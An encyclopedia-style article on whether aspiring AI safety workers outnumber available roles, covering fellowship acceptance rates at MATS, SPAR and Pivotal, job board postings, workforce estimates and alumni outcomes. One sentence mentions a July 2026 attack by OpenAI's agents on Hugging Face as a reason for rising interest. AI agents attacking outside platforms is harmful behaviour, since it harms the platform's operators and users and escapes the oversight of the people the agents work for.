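# The oversupply of aspiring AI safety workers relative to available roles

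## What counts as an oversupply, and how people enter the field

The AI safety field consists of people and organizations working to reduce large-scale risks from advanced AI. Technical researchers test models for dangerous behavior or study how to train them to do what their developers intend. Governance researchers and advocates work on laws, standards and company policies. Others run the organizations, hire staff and distribute funding. Since about 2023, courses, fellowships and career advice have brought far more people to the field than its training programs and employers take in. People in the field disagree about whether this is a surplus of capable workers or only a long queue of applicants.

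### The usual route in

A typical entrant starts by spending a few hours a week on an introductory course or in a student group. They then do a part-time project, usually with a mentor and often remotely, that produces something to show employers, such as a short paper or a policy memo. Next they join a full-time fellowship, a months-long program that trains them for AI safety work and lets employers observe them. Fellowships are usually mentored and often paid. After the fellowship, they look for a job at an AI company, nonprofit, university, government institute or think tank.

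People on this route often encounter six organizations. BlueDot Impact runs online introductory courses built around readings and small-group discussion. SPAR matches students and professionals with mentors for part-time, remote research projects. MATS pairs fellows with established researchers for about three months of full-time work, mostly in Berkeley and London. Pivotal runs a full-time research fellowship in London on technical and governance questions. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, researches AI policy and hosts fellows for a few months at a time. 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, publishes guides and a job board and advises people one to one.

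The fellowship route suits researchers best. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Żurek reviewed about three years of posts on hiring and concluded that fellowships seem to be the default way in for researchers. Generalists, who work in operations, program management or field-building, have a harder time because most fellowships select for research skill. Żurek thinks personal connections are generalists' most promising way to a first job. Some government jobs also require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, which fellowships can't provide. Żurek had been around the field for only four months and drew heavily on material published by MATS and one large foundation, so this account may lean toward their views.

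### Many applicants, or many good ones

People who talk about an oversupply often conflate three claims: that many people apply, that many qualified people apply, and that many qualified people end up with no useful role. A long list of applications supports only the first. In a 2025 discussion, *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, a job seeker reported about 25 applications since January, nearly all for posts that had drawn hundreds of candidates and one for a post that had drawn more than 1,200. A commenter, estimating from experience without a count, replied that over 800 of those 1,200 applications were surely careless or automated. The job seeker agreed that some applications were poor but maintained that there was enough talent among the rest.

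Many qualified people applied when Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, recruited research analysts in 2018. Muehlhauser (2019) reports in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* that more than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés and seemed committed to the foundation's mission. It hired five people. However, the posts were for general research rather than AI safety in particular, and a résumé is weaker evidence of ability than actual work.

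Rejection doesn't show that applicants ended up with nothing useful to do. A candidate who fails to get a fellowship and then does good work in a government department isn't part of an oversupply. The foundation offered to connect some of the strongest applicants with other employers, and Muehlhauser expected to wait several months before knowing how many hires would result. Finding out whether rejected applicants found useful work would require following them over time.

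Oversupply here means that more people clear a stated hiring bar than there are funded roles for them. The hiring bar is the level of ability below which an employer would rather leave a post empty, and the size of the oversupply depends heavily on where it is set. Suppose 300 people apply for 15 posts. If 60 of them clear the bar, the employer fills every post and 45 capable people go without. If the employer raises the bar until only 10 clear it, five posts stay empty and there is no oversupply, even though the applicants and the posts are the same. So a candidate who sees a surplus and a manager who sees a shortage may be looking at the same applications. Many fellowships may be applying something like the higher bar, since Żurek reports that they tend to accept fewer people than they have room for.

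### What an acceptance rate leaves out

An acceptance rate is offers divided by applications, and it can be far from a person's chance of getting into the field. Many AI safety fellowships have acceptance rates below 3%, by Żurek's count.

Suppose 2,000 people all apply to the same eight programs, each with 100 places. Each program accepts 5% of its applicants, but if nobody receives two offers, 800 of the 2,000 people, or 40%, get a place. Because each person applies eight times, there are 20 applications per place but only 2.5 people per place.

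This result depends heavily on the condition that nobody receives two offers. If each program chose its 100 people at random, a given person's chance of at least one offer would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, and about 670 people would hold all 800 offers between them. If the eight programs agreed perfectly about who was best, the same 100 people would receive every offer, so 5% of people would get an offer, the same as the share of applications that succeed. But if the programs kept waiting lists, 800 people would still end up with places, because each of those 100 people could accept only one offer and the other seven would go to someone else.

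A program's acceptance rate also doesn't show growth in the number of programs. Suppose the same 2,000 people apply to every program, and each program has 100 places. Going from four programs to eight raises the share of applicants who get in somewhere from 20% to 40%, but each program still reports a 5% acceptance rate. These figures don't show whether the 1,200 people left without a place with eight programs could have done the work, or whether the 800 fellows will find jobs.

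The rate also depends on the stage where counting starts. In the Open Philanthropy round, the foundation gave 12 people a three-month trial and hired four of them, or one in three. It hired a fifth person without a trial. Those five hires were about 9% of the 58 applicants who did best on the work tests, under 5% of the hundred-odd applicants with strong résumés, and a still smaller share of all applicants.

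### Short of people, short of money, short of room

An organization is talent-constrained if it would gain more from a suitable extra person than from the money to pay one. It is funding-constrained if suitable people are available but it lacks the money to employ them. *Constraints on effective altruism*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the difference with two organizations of ten staff each. One has $5 million a year and has spent a year trying to hire without finding anyone suitable. The other has under $1 million, which barely covers its costs, and cannot afford to hire the several suitable people who have written to ask for work. Both terms also apply to whole fields.

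In *On the concept of “talent-constrained” organizations* (2014), Naik asked why an organization with money doesn't simply offer higher pay, and collected possible answers, including the damage that unequal salaries do to morale. 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* (2018) calculates the cost of raising everyone's pay instead. If an employer with ten equally paid staff gives everyone a 10% raise to attract an eleventh, the raises add up to a full salary, so the new person costs about double. A commenter on Naik's post added that employers can bid only for talent they can recognize. The head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety nonprofit, agreed from experience. He had joined with no executive experience, and a colleague had joined with no research publications. He wrote that other good hires were probably available, but he did not know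 what they looked like.

The idea of "talent gaps" spread through effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do the most good with their money or careers, and the source of many of the AI safety field's early workers and donors. In *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), 80,000 Hours urged readers to think less about donating and more about direct work. It gave AI safety as an example, because major funders wanted to pay safety researchers but doubted that enough existed. Surveys in 2017 and 2018 appeared to support this view. The median leader of an effective altruist organization would have given up several hundred thousand dollars in donations to keep a recent junior hire, and millions to keep a senior one. Readers then asked why the same organizations hired slowly and turned away people who looked qualified. In *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of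 financial value on their previous hire* (2018), 80,000 Hours replied that the figures described people whom employers had already found, trained and come to trust, and were a poor guide to the value of the next applicant. A month later, in its list of nine misconceptions, it wrote that fields lack specific skills and rarely "talent" in general, and that a bottleneck does not make a job easy to get, because bottlenecks usually arise when the right people are rare.

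Some readers had already acted on the simpler message. In February 2019, *After one year of applying for EA jobs* described 20 applications, including one for Open Philanthropy's analyst post, that had taken a pseudonymous applicant seven to eight weeks of full-time work and led to no offer. The applicant had a German medical degree and eight peer-reviewed publications. In April, *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research that might help with job-search frustrations* recounted that the applicant had heard of talent gaps and expected a generally capable person to get hired fairly easily. *EA is vetting-constrained*, from March 2019, instead blamed a shortage of people to vet new organizations. It argued that with more vetting, donors could fund more employers, and competent people would find jobs there. In February 2026, a commenter under *80,000 Hours says we need more people* was still asking whether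 the jobs should come before the call for more people if organizations lack the management capacity to take more people on.

Absorption capacity is the number of new people a field's organizations can employ, manage and use well in a year. An organization can have money and good applicants and still be unable to grow because its managers have no time left. 80,000 Hours pointed out that in such a case neither funding nor skill is the constraint. A small organization that limits its own growth effectively has a fixed number of hiring slots each year. It gains a lot from a better person in each slot, and it turns away reasonable applicants once the slots are full.

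Absorption capacity also explains how a field can reject hundreds of juniors while senior roles stay unfilled. In October 2018, a commenter on the 80,000 Hours post thought that organizations concerned with the long-term future would take more or less everyone who could run a research group or manage an organization's operations, because such people add little to existing managers' workload and may reduce it. Juniors need training and direction, and nobody can manage dozens of them at a time.

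A hypothetical field has 50 team leads, who can each direct four juniors, and ten more lead posts that it cannot fill. It has room for 200 juniors. If 600 qualified people apply for junior roles, 400 will not get one, and recruiting more applicants at that level would not create more places. Filling a lead post, however, would open four more junior places. This field has both too many juniors for its roles and too few leads. Whether AI safety looks like this depends on how scarce senior supervisors are and on what else limits hiring.

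There is little direct evidence that surplus and shortage coexist. In the 2025 discussion, a recruiter for animal advocacy groups reported that employers had to readvertise 18% of about 380 high-impact roles between 2021 and 2024, against 2.5% of all other roles on the same job board, while skilled candidates struggled to get hired. Part of this gap comes from the definition, because the recruiter counted roles as high-impact partly if they required scarce skills. For AI safety, Żurek offers only the anecdotal observation that openings for generalists seem to attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations.

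## Applications and places at training programs

MATS has the best-documented acceptance rates of any AI safety training program. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. In summer 2026 it made offers to 126 of 2,203 applicants, or 5.7%.

### Whether the fall at MATS has stopped

The two most recent rates are roughly comparable because both are shares of everyone who submitted a first-stage application. For summer 2025, MATS also gave a rate of about 7% among people who completed every stage. The nearest equivalent for 2026 is 16% of the 804 people who reached the final stage. But a scoring system had already cut most of the other applicants by then, so the 16% and the 7% measure different things. MATS didn't specify which stage it counted for its 2022 rate of 33%. Even if that rate covered only people who finished the process,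 it had dropped to about a fifth of that by 2025.

The fall in the acceptance rate seems to have stopped for now. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows, which implies about 2,300 applicants at an acceptance rate of 4.3%. The two summers therefore drew similar numbers of applicants, and the rate rose mostly because MATS made more offers. This comparison is rough because the 98 fellows don't include people who declined offers. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025), a log of one person's applications, gives a rate of 8% for the winter cohort in between, but only from hearsay. MATS also added an autumn cohort in 2026, so a rejected applicant can now try three times a year.

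The summer 2026 numbers come from *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), a page on a website that names no author or publisher. The site's overview describes 31 analyses of mentors' ratings of fellows, an alumni survey and application records from five MATS cohorts, and recommends changes to MATS's next selection round. The analyses evidently use internal data, but it is unconfirmed whether MATS published or endorsed them.

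### How the summer 2026 selection worked

MATS first reviewed applications centrally for its Summer 2026 cohort. Before that, each "stream" (a mentor or group of mentors with their own research projects) reviewed its own applicants.

In the first stage, applicants described their background and motivation and picked the research tracks that interested them. A language model screened out people who clearly fell below a minimum bar, and 1,991 of the 2,203 applicants (90%) passed.

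In the second stage, a language model scored the remaining applications against set criteria. For the empirical track, which covers experimental research, research skills made up 50% of the total score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. Machine learning engineering made up 50% of the technical score, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. The research score counted in full if the applicant's experience directly matched the relevant streams. The system multiplied it by 0.85 if the experience was in an adjacent area and by 0.6 if the experience was in a distant one.

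Because of the multiplier, a capable researcher from another discipline can easily miss the cut. If two applicants both score 8 out of 10 for research, 7 for technical execution and 8 for soft skills, the one with directly relevant experience ends up with 7.65 and the one from a distant field with 6.05.

The second stage removed 1,187 people, more than any other stage, leaving 804 in the third. In the page's description, the number who advanced is about 600. That may refer only to the empirical track, for which the page's table lists 638, but the page doesn't explain the difference.

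In the third stage, applicants chose particular streams, and mentors took over the selection. Of the 804 applicants, 519 received an invitation to a work test or interview, or other serious consideration, from at least one stream. Streams ranked 189 people. MATS offered places to 126 of them and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

About 64% of applicants left the process before any mentor assessed them, largely because of the scores a language model gave them. This appears to be unusual. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek writes that staff at these programs are usually very skeptical of letting AI review CVs, except to reject the most obvious mismatches. Their skepticism has some basis, since application data explain at most about a quarter of the variation in how mentors later rate MATS fellows.

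The number of ranked applicants is a better measure of oversupply than the number of applications. For each offer, there were more than 17 applicants, but mentors ranked only 1.5. If mentors ranked only people they were willing to take, MATS had at least 63 more acceptable applicants than places that summer. The true surplus could be larger, because mentors looked closely at only 519 people and may have stopped ranking once they had enough names. It could also be smaller, if some mentors filled out their lists with people they had doubts about.

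### Research tracks compared

Success rates differed between tracks, although less than the raw numbers of offers might suggest.

| Track | Applied | Reached the mentors' stage | Ranked | Offered a place | Offers as a share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Technical Governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 | 5.2% |
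| Policy and Strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Compute Infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 14 | 6 | 2.2% |

The rows overlap because applicants could pick several tracks (about 1.6 on average), and the table counts each person in every track they picked. An applicant who chose both the Empirical track and the Policy and Strategy track, then got an offer from an empirical mentor, is counted among the 17 policy offers, so policy mentors may have filled fewer than 17 places.

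About 45% of policy applicants got through the central scoring to the mentors' stage, compared with 38% of empirical applicants. Mentors then ranked only 15% of those policy applicants, compared with 23% of the empirical ones. Policy mentors may have had fewer places to offer or found fewer suitable people, but the table doesn't show which. The gap between Technical Governance and the empirical track is too small to mean much, since four more offers would have closed it.

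In the page's table, Compute Infrastructure applicants had lower pass rates than empirical applicants at every stage, and Theory applicants had higher pass rates only when mentors decided whom to rank. This contradicts the page's commentary that both groups had higher pass rates at most stages.

### SPAR, Pivotal and the Anthropic Fellows Program

SPAR's part-time, remote format lets it take many more people than MATS. It accepted about 300 in one 2025 round, roughly three times as many as MATS took in a cohort. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects in fall 2025 got into at least one, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten.

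SPAR's mentors assess each project application separately, so each additional application gives a person another chance of getting in. People who submit eight applications are probably also more committed and better prepared than people who submit one, which may partly explain their higher acceptance rate.

Competition within SPAR was also very uneven. In fall 2025 the most popular project drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five.

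Pivotal says its nine-week fellowship usually accepts about 3% of applicants and that similar programs accept between 1% and 5%. Pivotal's summer 2026 cohort had room for about 25 people, which would imply roughly 830 applicants at a 3% acceptance rate.

Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models, runs its own fellowship for safety research. It designed the pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, and says in its latest call for applicants that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. The number of places has clearly grown, but the call doesn't include the number of applicants, so we can't calculate the acceptance rate from it.

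### Governance programs

First-hand figures for governance fellowships are scarcer. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* doesn't give an applicant count, and neither do the calls for the Horizon Fellowship, which places experts in AI and other emerging technologies in US federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years. Horizon's 2025 call advertised a community of more than 85 colleagues and alumni. A year later the number was more than 100, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). This suggests an intake of around 15 or 20 people a year, though both numbers are rounded. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) took twelve people in its first fellowship in 2024.

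The MATS tracks are therefore the best available evidence on competition for governance places, and they suggest acceptance rates of about 4% to 5%. Two programs in neighboring fields were even more selective. Tech Policy Press' *Fellowship Program 2025* reports more than 800 applications for nine fellowships on technology and democracy, a rate of about 1%. *Fifteen Elite Students Selected Inaugural Harris Social Impact Fellows* (2026), from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, reports nearly 800 applicants for 15 places in a new policy program open to science and engineering graduates. Low single-digit rates seem to be common for paid, prestigious fellowships, so they aren't good evidence of anything peculiar to AI safety.

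Low acceptance rates are not entirely new in the field. In 2022, when MATS still accepted a third of its applicants, a summer research program on existential risks in Cambridge took 24 people from about 650 applications, or just under 4%.

### Whether places have kept up with interest

A rough guess from Pivotal is that acceptance rates across AI safety programs stayed about the same over roughly two years, because capacity grew with interest. On this view, the strongest applicants became more exceptional, but the weakest person admitted was about as good as before. Pivotal grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. If its acceptance rate stayed at 3%, its applications grew from about 500 to nearly 1,300.

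MATS's recent record fits this account reasonably well. Its rate changed little between the summers of 2025 and 2026 compared with the earlier steep fall. Mentors also gave each of the four cohorts before summer 2026 an average rating between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10. These ratings are weak evidence of a steady standard, because mentors' expectations may have risen along with their fellows' ability.

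Other programs have become harder to enter. According to someone who knows it well, the Future Impact Group's program was fairly accessible to newcomers in 2023. It now accepts fewer than 2% of applicants. SPAR also seems to have become more selective in 2026. Kairos (2026), which runs SPAR, reported in *Kairos has raised $50M to build talent infrastructure for AI safety* that the latest round drew 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and that it expected to accept "well over 500" people. Accepting 500 would be a rate of about 8%. SPAR would need to accept 780 to match the 13% rate for its least active applicants in fall 2025.

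This comparison assumes that Kairos counted people, but Kairos doesn't specify whether the 6,000 are people or applications to individual projects. If they are applications, far fewer than 6,000 people applied, and the rate per person could be as high as before or higher.

SPAR grew from about 80 projects in an earlier round, when it planned to take just over 200 people, to more than 130 projects in spring 2026. But in the latest round, applications rose two and a half times within half a year, and few programs can find new mentors that quickly.

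A falling acceptance rate can overstate how much harder it has become for a capable person to get in, because many of the additional applications may be weak. Kairos thinks that the number of weak applications has risen a lot, and the number of strong ones more slowly. Suppose a program receives 2,400 applications, of which 1,000 are strong, and gives all of its 300 places to strong applicants. Six months later it receives 6,000, of which 1,500 are strong, and again gives all of its places, now 500, to strong applicants. Its overall acceptance rate has fallen from 12.5% to about 8%, but a strong applicant's chance of getting in has risen from 30% to about 33%.

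Many of SPAR's new applicants cited recent events, including Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, and the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. MATS had already chosen its summer 2026 fellows by July, so its 5.7% acceptance rate can't reflect any rise in interest after the attack, and the rate may well fall again.

### How many people become fellows each year

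Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. She also counts roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy work, and guesses that their graduates number in the mid-hundreds each year. Some of her figures, including the finding that many programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants, come from a study she had not yet published. The total is hard to check without a list of the programs she counted.

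Part-time programs probably account for a large part of the total, if she included them. Three MATS cohorts of about 120 would make 360 fellows a year. The Anthropic program has averaged perhaps a little over 100, and Pivotal has about 25 places per cohort. Together, these full-time programs take around 500 or 550 people. The latest round of SPAR, which is part-time, could match that alone. The total would then mix people who left their jobs for three months in Berkeley with people who gave a few hours a week to a remote project, and employers may not consider the two groups equally prepared.

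The number of people who complete training each year is somewhat lower than the number of completed fellowships, because some people do more than one. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 current and former fellows from nine programs, found that over 10% did another fellowship after their first. The analysis covered only programs that could lead directly to a job, so it did not count people who moved from SPAR to MATS.

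Even less is known about how many separate people apply. If SPAR's 6,000 applications came from 6,000 people, there were at least two or three people for every fellowship place in 2026, using Żurek's total, since many others must have applied only to other programs. That ratio is much lower than the 17 applicants per offer at MATS or the 33 implied by a 3% acceptance rate, mostly because the same people apply to many programs.

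### Why some places stay empty

Żurek found unfilled places at a few governance programs as well as at research fellowships, although most governance programs had plenty of applicants. She tentatively suggests that some programs struggle to find people who meet their basic requirements.

*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a 2026 post by someone who had received several rejections, argues that some rejected applicants are "near misses" who would have been a good fit had there been room. SPAR likewise tells applicants that its mentors often have more strong candidates than openings, and the MATS waiting list also suggests that some good candidates miss out for lack of places.

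Both accounts can be true, even of one program, because applicants compete for particular mentors. At SPAR, a mentor with five applications may find nobody who knows the right programming language, while the mentor with 249 turns away dozens who could do the work. The rejected candidates can't always move to the other project, because their skills may not suit it. Places can also go unused because someone withdraws late or a visa doesn't arrive in time.

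Żurek doesn't say how many places stayed empty or at which programs. Mismatches and late withdrawals could easily explain a small number. If established programs regularly leave a fifth of their places unfilled while rejecting 97% of applicants, either their standards are very high or most applicants fall well short of them. Either way, adding more places at the same standards would help few of the people now being rejected.

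## Job openings and what fellows do afterwards

In May 2023, 80,000 Hours' job board listed 110 roles in AI safety and policy. The forum post *Are there enough opportunities for AI safety specialists?* (2023), by a self-described outsider to the field, counted 72 in research or software engineering, 40 in operations and 15 in policy, with some in more than one category. Only 28 were entry-level research or software roles in the US, where at least 65,000 people a year graduate in computer science. If 1% of those graduates wanted to work in AI safety, there would be 650 people for 28 roles.

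Some of the 110 listings weren't real vacancies. Six of the research and engineering listings only invited expressions of interest, and nine of the operations listings were general applications. However, the figure of 23 graduates per post compares a whole year's 650 graduates with the 28 posts open at one time. If each post stayed on the board for two months before another replaced it, there would be 168 posts a year, or about four graduates per post.

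### Openings since 2023

The number of openings has grown since then, though probably more slowly in recent years. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) gives an average of 63 new AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024. Between mid-March 2023 and early March 2026, its job board listed 3,654 AI safety and security roles. At those monthly averages, about 1,870 of these were posted in 2023 and 2024, leaving nearly 1,800 for the next 14 months, or about 125 a month. If the two counts cover the same kinds of role, average monthly openings grew by 67% in 2024 and by only about 20% after that.

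Some of this growth may not be real, because 80,000 Hours also got better at finding roles. The board includes only jobs that its staff think could help reduce the largest risks from AI, and it misses jobs that employers fill through private networks. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes an arrangement that lets the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, hire some specialists without open competition. The institute wanted to compete for people who are used to starting a job about a week after applying. The institute still accounted for 215 of the 3,654 postings.

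More roles are also open at any one time. In 2026, 80,000 Hours listed 95 open safety, policy and security roles at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It listed another 108 at 17 specialist organizations, including 17 at the research nonprofit FAR AI and six at GovAI. The total of 203 is nearly twice the 110 roles on its whole job board in May 2023. That total excludes several large employers, such as the AI Security Institute, for which the list had no number.

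The mix of work has changed too, although the figures below compare a single day with three years of postings. A role can appear in more than one row.

| Type of work | Roles open in May 2023 | Postings, March 2023 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research or software engineering | 72 (65%) | 1,967 (54%) |
| Operations | 40 (36%) | 702 (19%) |
| Policy | 15 (14%) | 890 (24%) |

Part of the change comes from 80,000 Hours' own decisions. It moved strategy roles out of the operations category in mid-2024, and the growth in policy roles began around the time it ranked AI governance first among its recommended careers. In July 2026 it also stopped listing mid-career and senior roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change, because its staff now expect AI work to do far more good (*Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board*, 2026). This will make later counts of the whole board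 hard to compare with earlier ones, but it doesn't directly affect the number of AI roles.

### Posts for beginners

Few of these openings are for people without experience. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organizations on 17 June 2026. About 32 of them (46%) had senior titles, such as director or chief of staff, and only about four (6%) were early-career. A role qualified as early-career if its title included a word such as "intern", "fellow" or "junior", or if the employer asked for no more than two years' experience.

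The 6% may be too low, because only 11 of the 69 advertisements stated a minimum experience requirement, with a median of four years, and some of the other employers might have considered a strong recent graduate. The sample also covers only organizations whose hiring systems publish openings in a machine-readable form. In 80,000 Hours' figures up to early 2025, most roles were for people with one to nine years' experience, with fewer for complete beginners or senior people. Employers told 80,000 Hours that they would love to hire more people with long experience, but they often don't advertise those posts.

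### How many people work in the field

About 620 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in September 2025, and about 490 more worked on governance, advocacy and other non-technical tasks. One person made these estimates by compiling lists of organizations with the help of an AI research tool and visiting each organization's website to estimate its staff. In 2022, the same person estimated that the field had about 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers.

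The lists leave out many people, including academics who do relevant research without calling it AI safety and researchers at Chinese institutes. The technical list's counts of 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI also look low for companies of their size. The lists also overcount in places. Apart Research, a nonprofit, seems to appear twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. A staff member at a Cambridge research center thought only about a quarter of its 25 listed workers were relevant. The figure of 50 for the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI law, is closer to official numbers. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's staff work on AI safety.

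If 2,000 to 2,500 people finish research fellowships in 2026, as Żurek expects, there will be three or four new fellows for every technical worker on the 2025 list. The technical workforce grew by about 21% a year, or roughly 130 jobs, which is one new job for every 15 to 19 fellows.

Both ratios greatly overstate the gap. The 130 jobs don't include those that open when someone leaves, and the list clearly misses a lot of hiring. 80,000 Hours posted about 1,260 AI-related roles in 2024 alone, more than the estimated number of people in the whole field. Many of these roles were probably at AI companies, since six such companies accounted for 645 of the 3,654 postings over three years.

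There are also fewer fellows who need a job than there are fellowships, partly because some people do more than one. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, 139 of the 647 people studied (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. At ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, 20% did another one afterwards, compared with 7% at MATS. Other fellows are students who go back to their degrees, or people who kept their jobs while doing a part-time program.

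Suppose 2,000 fellowships end in a year and half are part-time. If 11% of the 1,000 full-time fellows go on to another fellowship and 20% return to a job or a degree, the remaining 690 are looking for work, about a third of the original 2,000. The 11% comes from the alumni data, but the other shares are only for illustration. Some part-time fellows will want jobs too, and the number known to have found one is fairly small. In a quick review of its programs, Kairos identified about 80 people who had moved into full-time roles, while SPAR alone now takes hundreds in each round.

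### Applications growing faster than jobs

Ryan Kidd, who helps lead MATS, reported in November 2025 that applications for its fellowship were growing 80% a year, while "deployed research talent" was growing only 25% a year. He didn't define that phrase, but it seems to mean researchers working in the field. The 25% rate is close to the 21% annual growth in the technical workforce and to the recent growth in job postings.

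If both rates held, applications per working researcher would grow by a factor of 1.44 each year (1.8 ÷ 1.25) and about triple in three years (1.44³ ≈ 2.99). Over those three years, applications would grow nearly sixfold and the number of researchers would nearly double.

Applications may already be growing more slowly, since MATS received about as many in summer 2026 as a year earlier. But the yearly total would still rise by half if its new autumn cohort drew as many applicants as each of the other two. Kidd also had a reason to emphasize the gap, since he was arguing that the field should give more support to people who start organizations and run training programs.

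### Applicants per post

Employers rarely publish how many people apply for each job. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a 2026 article, draws on interviews with 18 professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who lead organizations or work on recruitment. It reports that one organization received 670 applications for a single special projects post, and that a hiring manager regularly found at least 20 people in each round who looked ready to advance immediately. If such a round fills one post, at least 19 plausible candidates miss out, though some of them might not have done the job well. One organization found that people with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials.

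Job advertisements from GovAI suggest even heavier competition, although mostly for fellowships. GovAI's *Hiring Associate* describes the task of finding the top 30 candidates among 15,000 applications, and *Hiring Manager* mentions seasonal fellowships that draw thousands or tens of thousands of applications. Accepting 30 of 15,000 applicants would be a rate of 0.2%, far below the 4% to 5% on MATS's governance tracks. The 15,000 may be rhetorical or may combine several rounds, but governance fellowships could be much harder to enter than the MATS rates suggest.

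Government posts may draw fewer applicants per opening than those at some nonprofits, which draw hundreds. In June 2024, an official at the European AI Office said that more than 500 people had applied when it was recruiting data scientists and other staff, according to the news site Nordot. The report doesn't give the number of posts. The European Commission (2026) expects about 40 openings for contract staff in the same office in 2027, if the budget allows. If 500 people applied for those, there would be 12 or 13 applicants per post.

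Similar figures for technical research jobs are hard to find. The closest is MATS's 17 applicants per offer, which is for a fellowship.

These figures, like acceptance rates, overstate the competition because the same people apply repeatedly. If everyone applied for 25 posts, as the job seeker in the 2025 forum discussion had, and each post drew 500 applications, there would be only 20 people for every post.

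### Where fellows end up

MATS says that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 work in AI safety, and the share is similar in the dataset of alumni from nine programs. If these figures are accurate, most graduates of the well-known fellowships go on to work in the field, and most of the people who fail to enter it never completed one. However, the figures include people in a wide range of situations besides steady employment.

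In an earlier survey of alumni from its first four programs, MATS (2024) found that 78% of respondents were working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Only 49% of respondents had an alignment job or internship. The other 29% were doing independent research, which some people choose and others fall back on when they can't find a job. One respondent had spent years applying for any AI safety position that suited their circumstances and found living on short-term grants too stressful.

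Only 72 alumni replied, or 46%, so there were about 157 in total. If the other 85 were all working on alignment, the true share would be 90%. If none of them were, it would be 36%, and only 22% of all alumni would have had a job or internship in the field. The true share is probably below the survey's 78%, because people whose careers are going well have more reason to answer a career survey.

Recent fellows can also take a while to settle into a job. Some MATS fellows continue their research in an extension phase after the main program, and *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* followed one such group. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety. But only 6% were at technical safety organizations, while 33% were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a PhD and 17% hadn't found employment. Far fewer than 80% went straight into jobs, even though these fellows had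 more training than average.

The latest survey, which MATS sent to alumni in the third quarter of 2025, looks more encouraging but is hard to interpret. The results are on the unsigned website that analyzed MATS's summer 2026 selection. In every cohort, at least 83% of respondents were at an AI safety organization and at least half were at a "frontier lab", normally a company that builds the most advanced models, so the two categories must overlap heavily. The site's commentary gives a lower range of 50% to "80%+" for AI safety organizations. Each cohort had only four to 20 respondents, and those from summer 2025 had barely finished the program, so some may have counted MATS itself as their employer.

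The dataset of 647 people doesn't depend on who chose to answer a survey, because its compiler looked up LinkedIn profiles. But it includes only people who mentioned their fellowship there, and someone who left the field might well remove that mention. The dataset also includes some current fellows. The compiler had no formal definition of AI safety work and judged each case quickly, partly with AI tools. About 30 people (4.5%) worked at leading AI companies outside the teams explicitly responsible for safety, which may or may not count as a success, depending on the purpose of the fellowship.

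The surveys behind these figures covered only people who got in, so they can't show how much a fellowship improves someone's chances of finding work. If 80% of fellows end up in AI safety and 70% of the applicants who narrowly missed a place do, the fellowship raises the chance of working in the field by at most about 10 percentage points. If only 20% of the near misses do, missing a place hurts an applicant's prospects much more, and a much larger number of capable people may be leaving the field.

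## The case that there are too few organizations

If capable people leave AI safety because nobody has a job for them, new employers might keep some of them in the field. Marius Hobbhahn made this argument in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), soon after he started Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior. He admitted that founding Apollo had biased him. He thought that people should normally join an existing organization and learn from its staff, but that AI safety had too few places for this to work.

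### Hobbhahn's argument

The argument starts with the applicants employers reject. During a hiring round at Apollo, Hobbhahn thought its applicants alone could staff a handful of new organizations. Many could have worked at companies such as Google or Meta, or already did. Since Apollo had no long track record, he expected better-known employers to be rejecting even stronger people. A machine learning engineer who replied to him seemed to be an example. This reader had led a team, spent about a year and a half on independent safety research, and applied without success to many safety organizations. The reader then got a job through the post, so part of the problem may have been that employers and candidates couldn't find each other.

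Hobbhahn mostly assumed that existing organizations couldn't grow fast enough. Another reader, who used to favor expanding them, asked a few people at safety organizations and concluded that growth was harder than it looked. Larger organizations are harder to manage and slower to change direction, and one team's reputation affects the others.

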